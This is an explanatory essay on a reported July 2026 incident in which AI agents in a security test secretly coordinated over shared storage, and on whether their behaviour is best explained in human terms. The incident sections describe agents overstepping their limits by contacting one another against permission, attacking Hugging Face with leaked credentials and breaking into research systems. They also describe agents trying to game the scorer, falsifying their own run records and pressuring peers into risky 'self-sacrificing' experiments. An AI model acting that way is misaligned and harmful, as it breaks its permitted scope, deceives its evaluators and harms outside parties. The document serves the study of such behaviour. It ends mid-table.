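# Can AI agents' coordination and self-sacrifice be explained without anthropomorphism?

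## The July 2026 incident and what people disagree about

In July 2026, OpenAI gave a computer security test to tens of thousands of AI agents. Each agent had its own task and no permission to contact the others, but about 1,200 of them found a way to write to one another. They started joint projects, one of which grew into an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test so that the others would learn something. In the notes they wrote while working, agents called this "sacrifice" and the group "the collective".

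When a person does such a thing, we explain it by loyalty, or perhaps by pressure from the others. Since the first full accounts came out at the end of August 2026, people have argued about whether that kind of explanation fits a computer program, or whether scores, training and the imitation of human text account for everything the agents did.

### Agents, runs and scorers

A language model is a program that has learned to produce text from a very large body of existing text. It becomes an agent when someone runs it in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, a computer carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which then writes the next command. A run is one such session, from its start until the agent submits an answer or the session stops for another reason. In the July incident, each agent was a single run with its own task.

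Nearly all of the 1,200 agents were copies of one model, working at the same time in separate sandboxes (closed-off virtual computers). The end of a run did not affect the model, but it ended that session, along with its work so far and any chance it had of passing. Each agent also had a budget, which was the computation it could still use before its run ended. Budgets in July varied widely, and some agents could continue for days.

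Before it acts, a model of this kind works out what to do in a text it writes for itself, called its chain of thought. The fragments from July are clipped and often hard to follow ("We've found other agents!" is one of the clearer ones). They are the closest thing anyone has to a record of the agents' reasons, but people disagree about how accurately they reflect those reasons.

Models get much of their skill at long tasks from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The model attempts a task many times, a program grades the attempts, and training makes the actions that led to higher grades more likely. If a shortcut earns a high grade, it becomes more likely too, which engineers call reward hacking.

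The scorer is the program that automatically decides whether an agent has passed its task. In a test, unlike in training, the scorer's result does not change the model. The agents still spent several days trying to get around the scorer.

### A test with impossible tasks

The test was *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a set of 898 tasks built from real security holes in widely used software, all since repaired. The agent receives a description of one hole and an input that triggers it, and has to turn this into a working attack on a copy of the software. As proof, it must bring back a "flag", a piece of data that it cannot reach by legitimate means. To pass, the attack must also have used the hole named in the task. A second AI agent judges this from the record of the run, because models often get in by some other route.

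The test is hard. The best model that Wang and colleagues tried solved 157 tasks within two hours. They concede that some tasks may be impossible because their holes can't be exploited, and they do not have a worked solution for every task to check against.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible. OpenAI's account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), gives a smaller figure: before the incident, none of the company's models had produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Both figures can be right, because an agent can sometimes get the correct flag on a task that is impossible as set by exploiting a different vulnerability. The trouble started with the unsolved tasks, and 93% of the tasks that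 agents discussed with one another during the incident were among those 198.

OpenAI's version of the test left out the second check, so a correct flag would have passed however the agent came by it. The agents did not know this. Some had found the ExploitGym paper online, read there that a flag was necessary but not sufficient, and told others. Agents that had seen their flag by illegitimate means described themselves as "poisoned" because they expected the scorer to find the evidence in the record of their run and fail them. By OpenAI's estimate, all their later effort brought no improvement in score. Any explanation based on payoffs therefore has to use the payoffs the agents expected, because under the real ones their best option was to submit the flag and stop.

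### From the message board to the attack

Agents had written to one another before. The account in OpenAI's technical report begins on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note in storage shared with other agents, asking for a file it lacked. Such notes accumulated into a sort of message board. In early July, the volume of activity crashed the storage system. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the board, but the leaders handling the outage did not yet understand what the board was or why it mattered.

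Testing resumed on 7 July. Late in the evening of 8 July (all times are universal time), an agent that came to call itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, posted a request for ideas in the rebuilt storage. It had concluded that the security hole it was supposed to use led nowhere. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. This was the incident's main message board, but other agents had started a smaller one about five hours before this one, unknown to PHASEONE10841. Two boards in one day, on top of the one in May, suggest a tendency of the models more than a fluke.

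Within hours the agents had a general method for working out flags, and their next problem was getting the scorer to accept them. On the morning of 9 July, a new agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. Wijk and colleagues call it PHASEONE[big], where the bracket replaces a part of the name that OpenAI withheld. PHASEONE10841 handed over its notes, and PHASEONE[big] began assigning work. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others.

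Hundreds of agents joined these projects, which included attempts to tamper with the programs under test, the scorer and the agents' own records. In the period the investigators examined, the agents never found a general way past the scorer. They did reach some intermediate results that, in the investigators' judgement, even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. One reason is that an agent can learn certain facts about the scorer only after submitting its answer, when they can no longer help it, so one agent has to submit before others can use them. Wijk and colleagues use the term "self-risking experiment" for a test like this, in which an agent risks failing its own task to get information for the others.

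The same search led to the attack on Hugging Face. Agents were looking for data there that would show how the scorer worked, and some were looking for solutions to their tasks. On 10 July one agent found working login credentials that users of the site had left exposed online, and shared them on the board. Early on 11 July the same agent found a way to extract data from the company's servers, and within hours hundreds of others had dropped their projects to join in. About 700 agents eventually took part, including over 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began.

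Some agents refused. OpenAI quotes one that wrote in its chain of thought, "Clearly unethical. We won't." Others noted that the attack was outside their task and carried on.

The attack ended without a decision by anyone on the board. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. The investigators do not know why, but they suspect an outside process because the agents had not been discussing a common deadline. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. In the following days, agents broke into OpenAI's own research systems, and only on 19 July did a security alert there set off the inquiry that uncovered the whole affair. OpenAI publicly disclosed its part on 21 July.

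Between 8 and 13 July, the agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the main board. They shared information or ideas in over 37,000 of the messages, and asked a question or made a request in about 19,000.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on what OpenAI calls a "highly-persistent internal model", or HPIM, a research model that the company did not intend to release. About 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on public sale. Sol's share of the board's users was somewhat larger, at 122 of the 1,196 transcripts in the investigators' broadest set. The agents in the attack were a small, unrepresentative minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. Usually they had been given an impossible task, and OpenAI says the ones that drove the incident used an extraordinary amount of reasoning. We therefore can't infer from the incident how the typical agent in the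 test would have treated other agents.

### What the investigators had

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep AI systems under control. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and published on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report. They had a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of runs, including the raw chains of thought. They drew 100 messages at random, looked for the agents that had sent them, and concluded that their transcripts covered the senders of well over 95% of the messages.

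That is an unusually full record, even though AI agents had to do most of the reading. But the investigators could not ask HPIM new questions, because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident, and their agreement with the company excluded the question of how the behaviour had arisen in training. They could document what the agents did and what they wrote while doing it, but they left others to debate why a model would turn out this way.

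### Three questions in one argument

The argument started almost at once. On 29 August, *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), retold the story as a history of three secret AI civilizations. The next day, the neuroscientist Anil Seth called this "dangerously misleading" (Hurley 2026, *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI*). Many others joined in on both sides.

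Patel was accused of anthropomorphism, which Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* defines as giving human traits, such as intent, emotion or desire, to something that is not human. He did add human descriptions of his own, such as "brave comrades", but the agents were the first to use "sacrifice" and "collective". In a short summary of the full report, Greenblatt (2026) put "sacrificial" in quotation marks, and the phrase "self-risking experiment" seems to be an attempt to avoid the word. Even so, the full report describes agents that "expressed great excitement". Alex Mallen of Redwood, who helped Patel with research, told Axios that it is extremely hard to discuss the incident without such language.

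Much of the quarrel runs together three questions that have different answers and need different evidence.

One disagreement is whether the agents feel anything. If they do, then an agent that ended its run early may have lost something that mattered to it. The transcripts cannot settle this, because a model that has learned from human writing will produce "OH MY GOD" on making a discovery whether or not it feels anything. The press still took up this question first. *Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* (Wright, 2026) opened with the old debate about conscious machines and contrasted Patel's autonomous civilizations with bots "operating mindlessly according to the dictates of their code". That contrast leaves out agents that feel nothing but still pursue a goal.

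Whether the agents have goals is a separate question from whether they have feelings. A chess program presumably feels nothing, but it will defend its king against an attack it has never encountered, which is a good reason to say it has the goal of not losing. A motive, in this sense, is a goal that keeps steering behaviour when circumstances change. A model's statements about a goal are weaker evidence, because it can produce them without the goal steering its behaviour. If an agent writes that it wants to help its peers, experiments can test whether it still helps when it must give up more to help, when nobody asks, or when the peers can do nothing in return. Axios quotes Seth as saying that agents follow their code "just as water finds its way down a slope". This seems to deny that agents have either feelings or goals, but each denial needs a separate argument.

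People also disagree about which words to use. Suppose an agent with little budget left submits early so that the others learn something about the scorer, and its own chance of passing drops to nearly nothing. That is a functional description, which covers inputs, outputs, trade-offs and effects and makes no claim about feelings. "The agent sacrificed itself for the group" is shorter, but it adds that the agent had something to lose and acted for the others' sake, and it leads readers to expect similar conduct next time. The human word is justified if that expectation proves correct, even if the agent feels nothing; otherwise it is misleading, however natural it sounds.

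Some people, such as the software engineer Sean Goedecke in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, defend human terms and argue that treating agents as human-like is the better way to predict what they will do. Critics say these terms hide the real causes of the agents' behavior, especially training, and encourage readers to mistake programs for people. Others accept that the agents' language is human, since they learned it from us, but think the motives behind it may be alien. On this view, an agent could write fluently about sacrifice while pursuing something people have no word for.

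## What the agents did for one another and what it cost them

Most of the help the agents gave one another used little of their budgets. An agent that had worked something out posted it on the message board, and others built on it. Agents answered questions from agents with quite different tasks and sent one another more than 5,000 files. When Hugging Face locked the agents out, one of them posted that its stolen login no longer worked, although it had nothing to gain from telling anyone. Wijk and colleagues found a few explicit trades, such as two agents that each agreed to look after a file for the other in case one of them crashed, but trades were a very small part of the traffic. Agents preferred projects that would also help with their own tasks, but the investigators noticed none that tried to benefit from the others' work without contributing.

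A smaller number of agents risked or gave up much more. Some ran experiments that could crash their own session or make them almost certain to fail, and at least one agreed to end its run with a very large budget unspent. Nobody knows how many agents took such risks. The investigators searched the board for reports from one kind of experiment and got 351 hits, but they think most of those are not reports of that experiment.

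There are reasons to be careful with the cases the investigators published. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, found and summarised many of them. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so it may have made the agents look better organised and better intentioned than they were. OpenAI also let the investigators quote only thirty fragments of chain of thought, so they had to paraphrase the rest. The messages from the board are verbatim, apart from short redactions.

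### Assignments, owners and vetoes

The board had no administrator, and any agent could post under any name. The only order came from agents assigning and accepting work. Agents often stated their remaining budget in their messages, so others could see which had enough left for a long job and which would soon stop running.

PHASEONE[big]'s share of all assignments averaged about a tenth over the time it was active. It was closer to 20% on 9 July and had fallen to about 5% by 11 July, as PHASEONE[big] slowed down and the coordinators of the Hugging Face attack became busier. Its influence extended beyond its own messages, and 9 of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had at some point received work that traced back to it. Its raw chain of thought contains a practical reason for organising the others: "We can coordinate broad coalition, but too many duplicate efforts."

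On the morning of 9 July, PHASEONE[big] asked PHASEONE10841 for its notes and promised credit and collaboration in return. PHASEONE10841 agreed. Its reasoning, again quoted from the raw text, was about budgets: "They have [large remaining budget], can take over research." According to the investigators' paraphrase, PHASEONE[big] then called PHASEONE10841 its predecessor and decided to thank it.

PHASEONE10841 lost almost nothing by handing over its notes, since the two agents had the same task and it could still use the notes itself. It was still running its own tests after the middle of that afternoon, so the handover was not a last act before its run ended. Other agents did pass on what they knew just before their runs ended, when they had no further use for it.

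Hundreds of agents worked on shared files and machines, so they also needed ways to avoid interfering with one another. An "owner" was the agent in charge of a project or a shared file. Agents used HOLD to tell others to wait or to leave something alone, and VETO to block a proposal. OpenAI describes the result as a protocol for directing messages, sharing tools and resolving conflicting actions. The investigators counted about one message in twenty as this kind of coordination.

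Some agents kept to these rules even when the rules got in the way of the work. In one team, only agent B was allowed to write a certain file. The file disappeared, B did not answer, and its teammate D had a working copy. D hesitated: "Is violating single writer worse than missing?" (raw). It looked up what another agent had done in a similar situation, announced a countdown so that anyone could object, and put its copy in place when nobody did. B later came back and thanked D.

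A veto could also stop a plan altogether. One agent had found email credentials on a hacked machine and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It put the idea to the board first, and dropped it after another agent vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system). The vetoing agent was probably itself taking part in the attack on Hugging Face.

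At other times the conventions had very little effect. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and took their silence as consent. Another found login credentials for a cloud service and reasoned that it was free to try them because nobody had posted a HOLD. A third remarked that many agents were ignoring a hold, but that it would continue to respect the hold itself. When one agent found that somebody had changed a shared file despite its HOLD, it suspected a reckless or malign agent and rushed to change the file back.

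On 13 July an agent admitted it had accidentally posted as another agent and set off an action it had not intended. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically so readers could check who had sent them. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published the keys needed to check their signatures, and the board held 429 signed messages. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signature without checking it.

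### Why "poisoned" agents thought they had little to lose

The agents did not all put the same value on their own runs. Much depended on whether an agent considered itself poisoned.

Poisoned agents expected the scorer to look for the flag's first appearance in the record. Even if an agent later staged a perfectly convincing attack, the earlier mention would still be there.

This belief was reasonable. The ExploitGym paper supported it, and the agents' own instructions said they would fail if they used any route except the intended one. But as Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI's version of the test did not check which route the agents used.

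So the agents had their own prospects backwards. An agent became poisoned by seeing the correct flag for its task, so poisoned agents had an answer that would have passed, yet the others regarded them as having the least to lose.

The same belief led agents to protect those that were still "clean". They sometimes warned new arrivals not to look at the flag for their own task. An agent called DUPB, which had not seen its flag, once asked whether it could use a new trick to fake a legitimate success. GSTX[big], which had announced the trick, answered that it could but shouldn't yet, because the trick needed more testing and a failed attempt might poison DUPB, whose chance of a clean pass mattered more than the experiment. Here the group held back to protect one agent's score, the reverse of what happened in the self-risking experiments.

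Poisoned agents didn't necessarily give up on their own runs. Several projects on the board aimed to find ways to remove the evidence, and one might succeed while an agent with days of budget left was still running. PHASEONE[big] was itself poisoned, and finding such a way was one of its two main aims. A large remaining budget was therefore still useful to a poisoned agent, and ending its run early meant giving up that chance.

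### The volunteers of 9 July

The first dramatic loss began with an accident. Early on 9 July, agent 10147 reported that its sandbox had crashed and returned to an earlier state. Its target (the copy of the software it had to attack) seemed to have restarted too. Agents on the board asked whether they could trigger a restart deliberately, since it might bring up an easier target.

An agent called 62370 urged another, 53927, to volunteer for a test that would show the others whether an agent could trigger a restart and come back from it. 53927 risked losing the rest of its run, and 62370 openly told it that its small remaining budget was at stake. 53927 accepted and promised to report back.

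It never did. Over the next ten minutes the others grew more certain that it was gone, and one agent declared the loss "CONFIRMED_PERMANENT" and told everybody not to repeat the test. The transcript of 53927 stops right after the experiment, which is consistent with a permanent loss, although some transcripts in the collection break off early for other reasons. The investigators quote nothing from its chain of thought, so we don't know whether it thought itself poisoned or how it weighed the request. The other agents learned from the loss that this method could end a run for good, and they became much more careful about forcing restarts.

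The same morning, 49903 proposed a way to study the scorer. Before submitting its answer, an agent could arrange for a report on the grading to reach the board after the agent's run had ended. The agent would never see the report. If the arrangement malfunctioned, it might disturb the grading and keep the agent from passing.

Several agents near the end of their budgets tried this at once. PHASEONE[big] had not yet taken an interest in the idea and began recruiting for these experiments only later. The agents were going to submit soon anyway, so trying it only added to their risk of failing and perhaps took a little time. One wrote in its raw chain of thought that the results were "not useful to us, but shared pool. Still add." The investigators reported that another described its contribution as altruistic, but they were paraphrasing, so we can't tell whether the agent used that word.

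Some of these agents triggered their own reports by mistake and had to apologise to the board for the false alarm. A few got a real signal from the scorer, but the others learned little from it beyond the fact that the method worked.

When its own run was nearly over, 49903 had prepared a more ambitious version, which might have revealed a way to pass without the flag. Nobody seems to have asked it to. But it was over 90% confident in the board's method for working out flags, so it expected the new trick to help in fewer than 5% of cases. It first put the risk of spoiling its own submission at over 10%, then at perhaps over 20%. It wrote "Keep simple" (raw) and deleted the new version minutes before submitting. The investigators don't report whether it passed.

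Agent 49903 came up with an experiment that other agents then took risks to run, but it withdrew when the risk to itself looked too high. Any explanation of why agents helped one another has to account for this withdrawal as well as the cases where agents went ahead.

That evening, volunteers were testing ways to falsify the records of their own runs. The agent ARVO66040 told everyone to stop one of these tests after all the agents running it suddenly went quiet. Seven agents stopped running in the five minutes before the warning, while no more than four stopped in any other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours. The investigators did not have time to confirm that the test was the cause. Another agent's transcript ends about 22 seconds after its first successful test, and the investigators think the agent probably made a mistake that ended its run.

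### Recruiters and the agents they pressed

The experiments on the scorer had petered out after the first morning. PHASEONE[big] revived them by appointing a series of agents to run the project and telling them to find others whose budgets were nearly spent. Wijk and colleagues call these long-running agents recruiters. The arrangement made some sense because an agent with a few minutes left gives up less than one with a few days, and a poisoned agent, according to what agents on the board believed, gives up even less. It also let the recruiters keep their own runs.

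Several recruits tried on 10 July and got nothing back. Early on 11 July the recruiters found URI23816B, and a dozen or more agents offered it ideas and files. It also got bad advice from an agent called ARC23991NEW, which had concluded from two earlier waves of crashes that another was due and persuaded agents working on the experiment to hurry. No wave came at the predicted time.

After URI23816B submitted its task, a message appeared on the board that revealed part of how the scorer ran. Later agents used this to design better experiments. Of the recruits whose results we know, URI23816B gave the others the most useful information. There is no record of whether it passed its own task.

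One of the later experiments went to EARLY[big], which still had a very large amount of its budget left and would lose it by submitting early. The other agents hoped for a more precise account of the grading than URI23816B had given them. EARLY[big] already considered itself poisoned, but it still balked: "sacrificing now yields oracle for team, but forfeits our chance?" (raw; "oracle" seems to mean the information that the experiment would produce). Other agents pushed it to go ahead, with a message that included "SACRIFICE_FINAL_NOW". It gave in: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." (raw).

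The investigators found this case late and couldn't determine how it turned out. The other agents may have learned a great deal or nothing. It is even unclear whether EARLY[big] lost anything, because it should have passed if it submitted the correct flag.

In November, i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) retold what appears to be the same case, drawing on an analysis by Or Rubin, a sociology researcher at Tel Aviv University. The article mentions other agents' repeated encouragement but omits that the agent thought it was poisoned. Without that detail, the agent seems to give up a good chance of passing, although by its own estimate the chance was close to zero.

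Recruiters also looked for agents to experiment on the test set-up. In these experiments an agent disabled its own target, hoping the set-up would replace it with an easier one that the agents had prepared. If that failed, the agent couldn't get the original target back and was almost certain to fail its task. The investigators suspect that the plan may have rested on a misunderstanding of how the test worked, in which case no volunteer could have succeeded.

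One agent received permission for such an experiment on the condition "YES_if_you_accept_permadeath". In video games, permadeath means that a character who dies cannot come back. Here it meant that the run might be beyond rescue. The agent believed it was poisoned and that the scorer might reject even a successful attack. Its raw chain of thought includes "For our own, no way fix" and, a little later, "Team asks test." It decided to go ahead. The investigators don't say what happened to it or what the others learned.

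KAM1196A took longer to decide. It had promised to run an experiment on its own target, reasoning (raw) "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." Then it tried to postpone the experiment for two hours. Another agent, ARVO36861B, argued that because KAM1196A was poisoned, it would lose nothing in the scoring, while the result "saves hundreds". ARVO36861B ended its message with "please honor commit".

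KAM1196A's reply, in its raw chain of thought, is the most conflicted passage the investigators published. The agent wrote that its "gut says don't throw away [remaining budget]" but that "continuity and fairness says go", and it ended with "We'll honor."

In a message that the investigators had to piece together from two fragments, ARVO36861B also seems to have asked KAM1196A to submit a deliberately wrong answer in place of the flag. If so, complying would have turned a pass into a fail, and the assurance that KAM1196A had nothing to lose was wrong, though neither agent could have known this.

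KAM1196A's reasoning suggests that it would go through with the experiment, but the investigators could not confirm that it did. An agent of the same name was making progress on a different project on the morning of 11 July. ARVO36861B's message has a time but no date, so by that morning KAM1196A may have survived the experiment, backed out of it, or not yet reached it.

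## The case for describing the agents in human terms

It is hard to describe what happened with KAM1196A without saying that it wanted to keep its budget, believed it had made a promise, and let another agent persuade it. Defenders of human terms think this is because goals and beliefs explain what the agents did, and that an account without them is harder to understand and no more accurate.

### Patel's three civilizations

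Patel's essay brought this view to a large audience. He spent three days reading the two reports on the incident, 38 and 91 pages long, and set out to tell the whole story "in plain English". In his version, three secret AI civilizations rose one after another inside OpenAI. The first grew up around the message board of May and June, the second attacked Hugging Face, and the third took over part of OpenAI itself. He likens two agents in the second civilization, PHASEONE10841 and PHASEONE[big], to Philip of Macedon and Alexander the Great. He gives agents a "life span" where the investigators refer to a budget, and describes them as "super desperate" over impossible tasks and "giddy with excitement" when they find the board.

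Patel also describes causes that don't involve feelings. He explains that OpenAI was training the model to work with other agents and to keep trying when a task seemed impossible. He adds that using the message board helped the model score higher in training, so training reinforced the habit. He gives these explanations alongside the human ones and evidently sees no conflict between them.

After early criticism, Patel added a defence, which Wright quotes at length. Patel wrote that human terms seem "entirely natural and appropriate" to anyone reading the agents' messages and chains of thought. If more than a thousand members of an alien species set up a secret channel, organised themselves into hierarchies and knowingly sacrificed themselves for shared goals, he would call that a civilization without hesitation. He concedes that all abstractions are imperfect, but sees no value in refusing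 to use "the language of intention, motivation, and collaboration" for behaviour that he thinks makes no sense without it.

This defends only part of what the essay says. Intention, motivation and collaboration concern goals and how agents pursue them, and an agent can have all three without being giddy. "Civilization" is another kind of claim, about size and continuity. The size is real, but OpenAI had erased the first board before the July test began. What carried over was presumably what the model had learned in training, which isn't how people usually inherit a civilization.

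Mallen's remark to Axios about how hard it is to avoid human language is more modest, and it began with "These aren't humans". Mallen also compared earlier cheating by AI models to students peeking at an answer sheet during a test, and the cheating in July to a whole class secretly getting together to break into the teacher's office after school and rewrite their answers. Only the students in the second case share a plan. A complete list of the agents' commands would contain every step of such a plan, but a reader would still have to work out what the steps were for.

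Critics also find human terms hard to avoid. The economist Christian Catalini insisted that the agents "did not want to sacrifice themselves", but also wrote that they were "solving the problem" their makers had trained them on, which comes close to saying they had a goal. Wright is sure that the agents are not conscious, but admits using "groupthink" and "altruism" in earlier coverage of the hack.

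Some of Patel's defenders go further and accuse the critics of being unable to describe what happened in a useful way. The investigators' report is a good test of this accusation because they chose their words carefully. They replace "sacrifice" with "self-risking experiment", and the reader loses nothing. But Wijk and colleagues also write that PHASEONE[big] had "two primary objectives" and that agents believed the scorer would read their transcripts. Without those statements, they could not have explained why agents that already had a correct answer kept working for days. The accusation is therefore fair against anyone who would ban talk of goals and beliefs, but not against a critic who objects only to talk of feelings.

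### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed the best-known version of this way of thinking. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he used a chess-playing computer to distinguish three ways of predicting what a thing will do. He called them stances because the person making the prediction chooses which one to take.

From the physical stance, we predict what a thing will do from its physical makeup and the laws of physics. In principle, we could work out a chess program's next move by following every voltage in the computer, but nobody could actually do it. From the design stance, we ignore the physics and assume the thing works as its makers intended. We expect an alarm clock to ring at seven because we set it to seven, and we don't need to know whether it has a spring or a battery. A programmer could predict the chess program's move by tracing how its code searches through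 possible moves and rates the resulting positions, but for a strong program this too would take far too long by hand.

From the intentional stance, we also ignore the code and treat the program as a rational player. We use the information it has to work out what it should believe about where the pieces stand and which moves are legal. We assume it should want to win and to keep its king safe, and we predict that it will make the move that best serves those goals given those beliefs. A good chess player who has never seen any code can predict many of the program's moves this way. Goedecke gives the example of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. "Stockfish is trying to protect its king" explains a move better than "Stockfish is multiplying floating-point numbers", although both statements are true.

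Goedecke's other example is a company. People say that Amazon "wants" one thing or "is afraid of" another, even if nobody who works there has that feeling, and no one takes this to mean that the company itself has emotions. Talking this way is useful because someone who thinks Amazon is afraid of a rival will expect it to spend money on keeping the rival out.

We could take the intentional stance towards anything, so Dennett needed a rule for when it is worth taking. In his example of a bad case, we say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay where it is, but we already knew that. The intentional stance is worth taking when it lets us reliably predict a great deal of varied behaviour that we could not, in practice, predict from the physical or design stance.

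Dennett holds that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it reliably predicts its behavior, and that there is nothing more to having them. Other philosophers disagree. Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in an immense table, and argued that it would have no intelligence however well it talked. If Block is right, successful prediction does not prove that the agents have beliefs, though it is still a good reason to use the word.

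Seth compares the agents to water running down a slope. The water is like the lectern, because saying that it wants to reach the sea tells us nothing new about where it will go. The agents are different, and the best evidence is what they did because of a false belief.

Someone who knew only how OpenAI's scorer really worked would have predicted that the agents would submit their flags and stop. The agents kept working because they thought the scorer was "causal", their word for one that checks how an agent got its flag. If PHASEONE[big] wants to pass and believes this, it needs to make its flag look honestly earned and to hide that it has already seen the flag. Replacing the target program with an easier one could do the first but not the second. Tampering with the grading could do both, and so could tampering with the logs if agents could alter old entries as well as new ones.

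PHASEONE[big] assigned these three approaches to other agents. Wijk and colleagues believe the approaches account for most of the activity on the board between the evening of 9 July and the start of the attack on Hugging Face. The commands that agents used to replace a program have little in common with those they used to edit a log except their purpose, so a description without purposes would miss the connection.

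The intentional stance also has limits. When a system's goals and beliefs no longer explain what it does, it makes sense to switch to what Dennett calls the design stance, as the investigators did when they came to suspect that an outside process had caused the simultaneous stop on 12 July.

A bigger weakness of the stance is that several sets of goals can fit the same act, so we can't use it to tell which the agent had. EARLY[big] agreed to end its run with most of its budget unspent. An agent might do this because it wanted the others to pass, because it gave in to pressure, or because it had given up on its own score.

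Even so, the incident has persuaded at least one prominent doubter that AI systems have goals. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) recalls a January 2025 conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone. Gowers's main argument then was that an AI would have to want things before it could want to kill us, and he doubted that it wanted anything. He has since dropped this argument. Cheung's *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what 'AI wants' means* quotes him as saying that the Hugging Face incident and others like it have settled the matter "beyond all reasonable doubt". By a want, Gowers means "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims", and he explicitly excludes felt urges. Cheung compares this to saying that a cat scratching at the door wants to come in, without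 asking what the cat feels.

### Did anyone predict this?

Goedecke goes further than Gowers by claiming that thinking of agents as broadly human-like is the best way to predict them. Goedecke contrasts this with the view that language models are "stochastic parrots", critics' term for programs that string words together by probability without understanding them. Goedecke accepts that both views fit the facts. We can say that the agents decided to work together, or that their training conditioned them to take certain actions.

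Goedecke lists four things about the incident that he thinks the human-like view explains better: some agents let others persuade them to sacrifice themselves for the greater good, agents worked on things that brought them no immediate benefit, a hierarchy of planners and executors emerged, and some agents argued or refused to cooperate. He argues that we get all of this "out of the box" if we expect agents to behave roughly like people, but need a new theory for each item if we think of them as ordinary computer programs. He expects the resemblance because models learn from human text and companies then train them to have a personality.

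Goedecke's list describes what happened well, but he drew it up afterwards. He writes that the human-like side "arguably" predicted coordinated and self-sacrificing agents as early as 2009, while the other side was still mocking the idea of working agents in April 2025. In a footnote he admits that this comparison is partly unfair, because how capable agents are may have nothing to do with how human they are. People who thought agents would never work were wrong about their abilities, but that doesn't show that working agents resemble us.

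To predict the incident, someone would have had to write before July that agents in separate sandboxes would recruit one another for risky experiments, and estimate roughly how many would agree. One of the three investigators published an essay on the incident titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. If the attack surprised someone who studies such dangers for a living, thinking of the agents in human terms can't have made it very easy to predict.

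The human description also fits too easily, because people share and hoard, obey and rebel, so almost anything the agents did would have looked human to somebody. Most of the agents active on the board joined the attack on Hugging Face, and a few refused. "They behave like people" is true of both groups and doesn't explain why far more joined than refused. Some of Goedecke's items also assume what he is trying to show. "For the greater good" is a claim about motive, but several of the agents that agreed to risky experiments thought their own runs were already worthless.

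A mechanical account also doesn't need four separate theories, because training a model to collaborate and persist, as Patel says OpenAI did, might produce helpfulness, teamwork and a refusal to give up together. Goedecke replies to part of this argument that anyone who thinks a parrot trained on human writing would naturally act like a human has "arrived at the human-like side without knowing it". That is fair if "human-like" refers only to behaviour. The human-like view is then compatible with an explanation by training, just as describing a chess program as "protecting its king" is compatible with explaining its moves by its code. But the view becomes a first guess about what agents will do, and we would still need to know about their training to tell where the guess will fail.

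The intentional stance works better when we attribute particular beliefs and goals to the agents instead of a general likeness to people. If agents want to pass and think that a poisoned run is nearly worthless, we should expect recruiters to approach poisoned agents, and they did. We should also expect an agent to back out when it thinks the risk to its own score has gone up, as 49903 did. These are also explanations after the fact, but the transcripts could be used for a fair test. Two people could read a run up to the point where one agent asks another for a sacrifice, and write down a prediction before reading on. One would use goals and beliefs, the other only budgets and the wording of the request, and they could compare how often each was right.

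### Denial can be a mistake too

The primatologist Frans de Waal argued that avoiding human terms is often not the cautious choice with animals, although those who avoid them usually think it is. In the 1990s he coined the word "anthropodenial" for blindness to the human-like characteristics of other animals, or to our own animal-like ones. Chimpanzees, for example, often kiss after a fight. A scientist anxious not to sound sentimental might call this "mouth-to-mouth contact", which would hide the fact that the animals are making up.

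De Waal argued that when two closely related species act alike in similar circumstances, they probably do so for similar reasons, because that is the simpler assumption. Anyone who explains the behavior one way in people and a quite different way in chimpanzees has to account for the difference.

The same warning applies to some extent to AI. An engineer who sees a crash like the one in early July only as a storage system breaking has little reason to ask what the agents were trying to do with that system.

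But de Waal was relying on common descent. Chimpanzees and humans inherited their brains from ancestors they shared until a few million years ago, so similar behaviour is likely to have similar causes inside them. A language model instead learned from our writing. This makes it likely to use our words, and perhaps to follow our patterns of cooperation, but a system can learn to produce what people write without having whatever made them write it. De Waal's argument is therefore a good reason not to rule out goals in advance, but a much weaker reason to believe the agents have feelings.

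### One sentence at three strengths

Cheung recommends "weak" anthropomorphism, which uses human words to predict what agents will do, and warns against the "strong" kind, which treats them as human in every respect. The strong kind can also make people underestimate agents. Someone might reason that because no human would go to such lengths for a stupid test, an agent won't either. That would have been a bad mistake in July, and the agents fit a human pattern poorly in several other cases too.

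The difference between weak and strong is easiest to see in a single sentence. Patel describes PHASEONE10841's reaction after other agents had found the board: "PHASEONE10841 was delighted by this underground brotherhood it had created." His sentence is the last of these three versions.

| Strength | Description |
|---|---|
| Functional | PHASEONE10841 posted a request for help in storage that other agents could read. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting there, and it later shared its notes with them. |
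| Intentional | PHASEONE10841 believed that it could not solve its task in the intended way. It wanted help and thought that other agents might be able to give it. |
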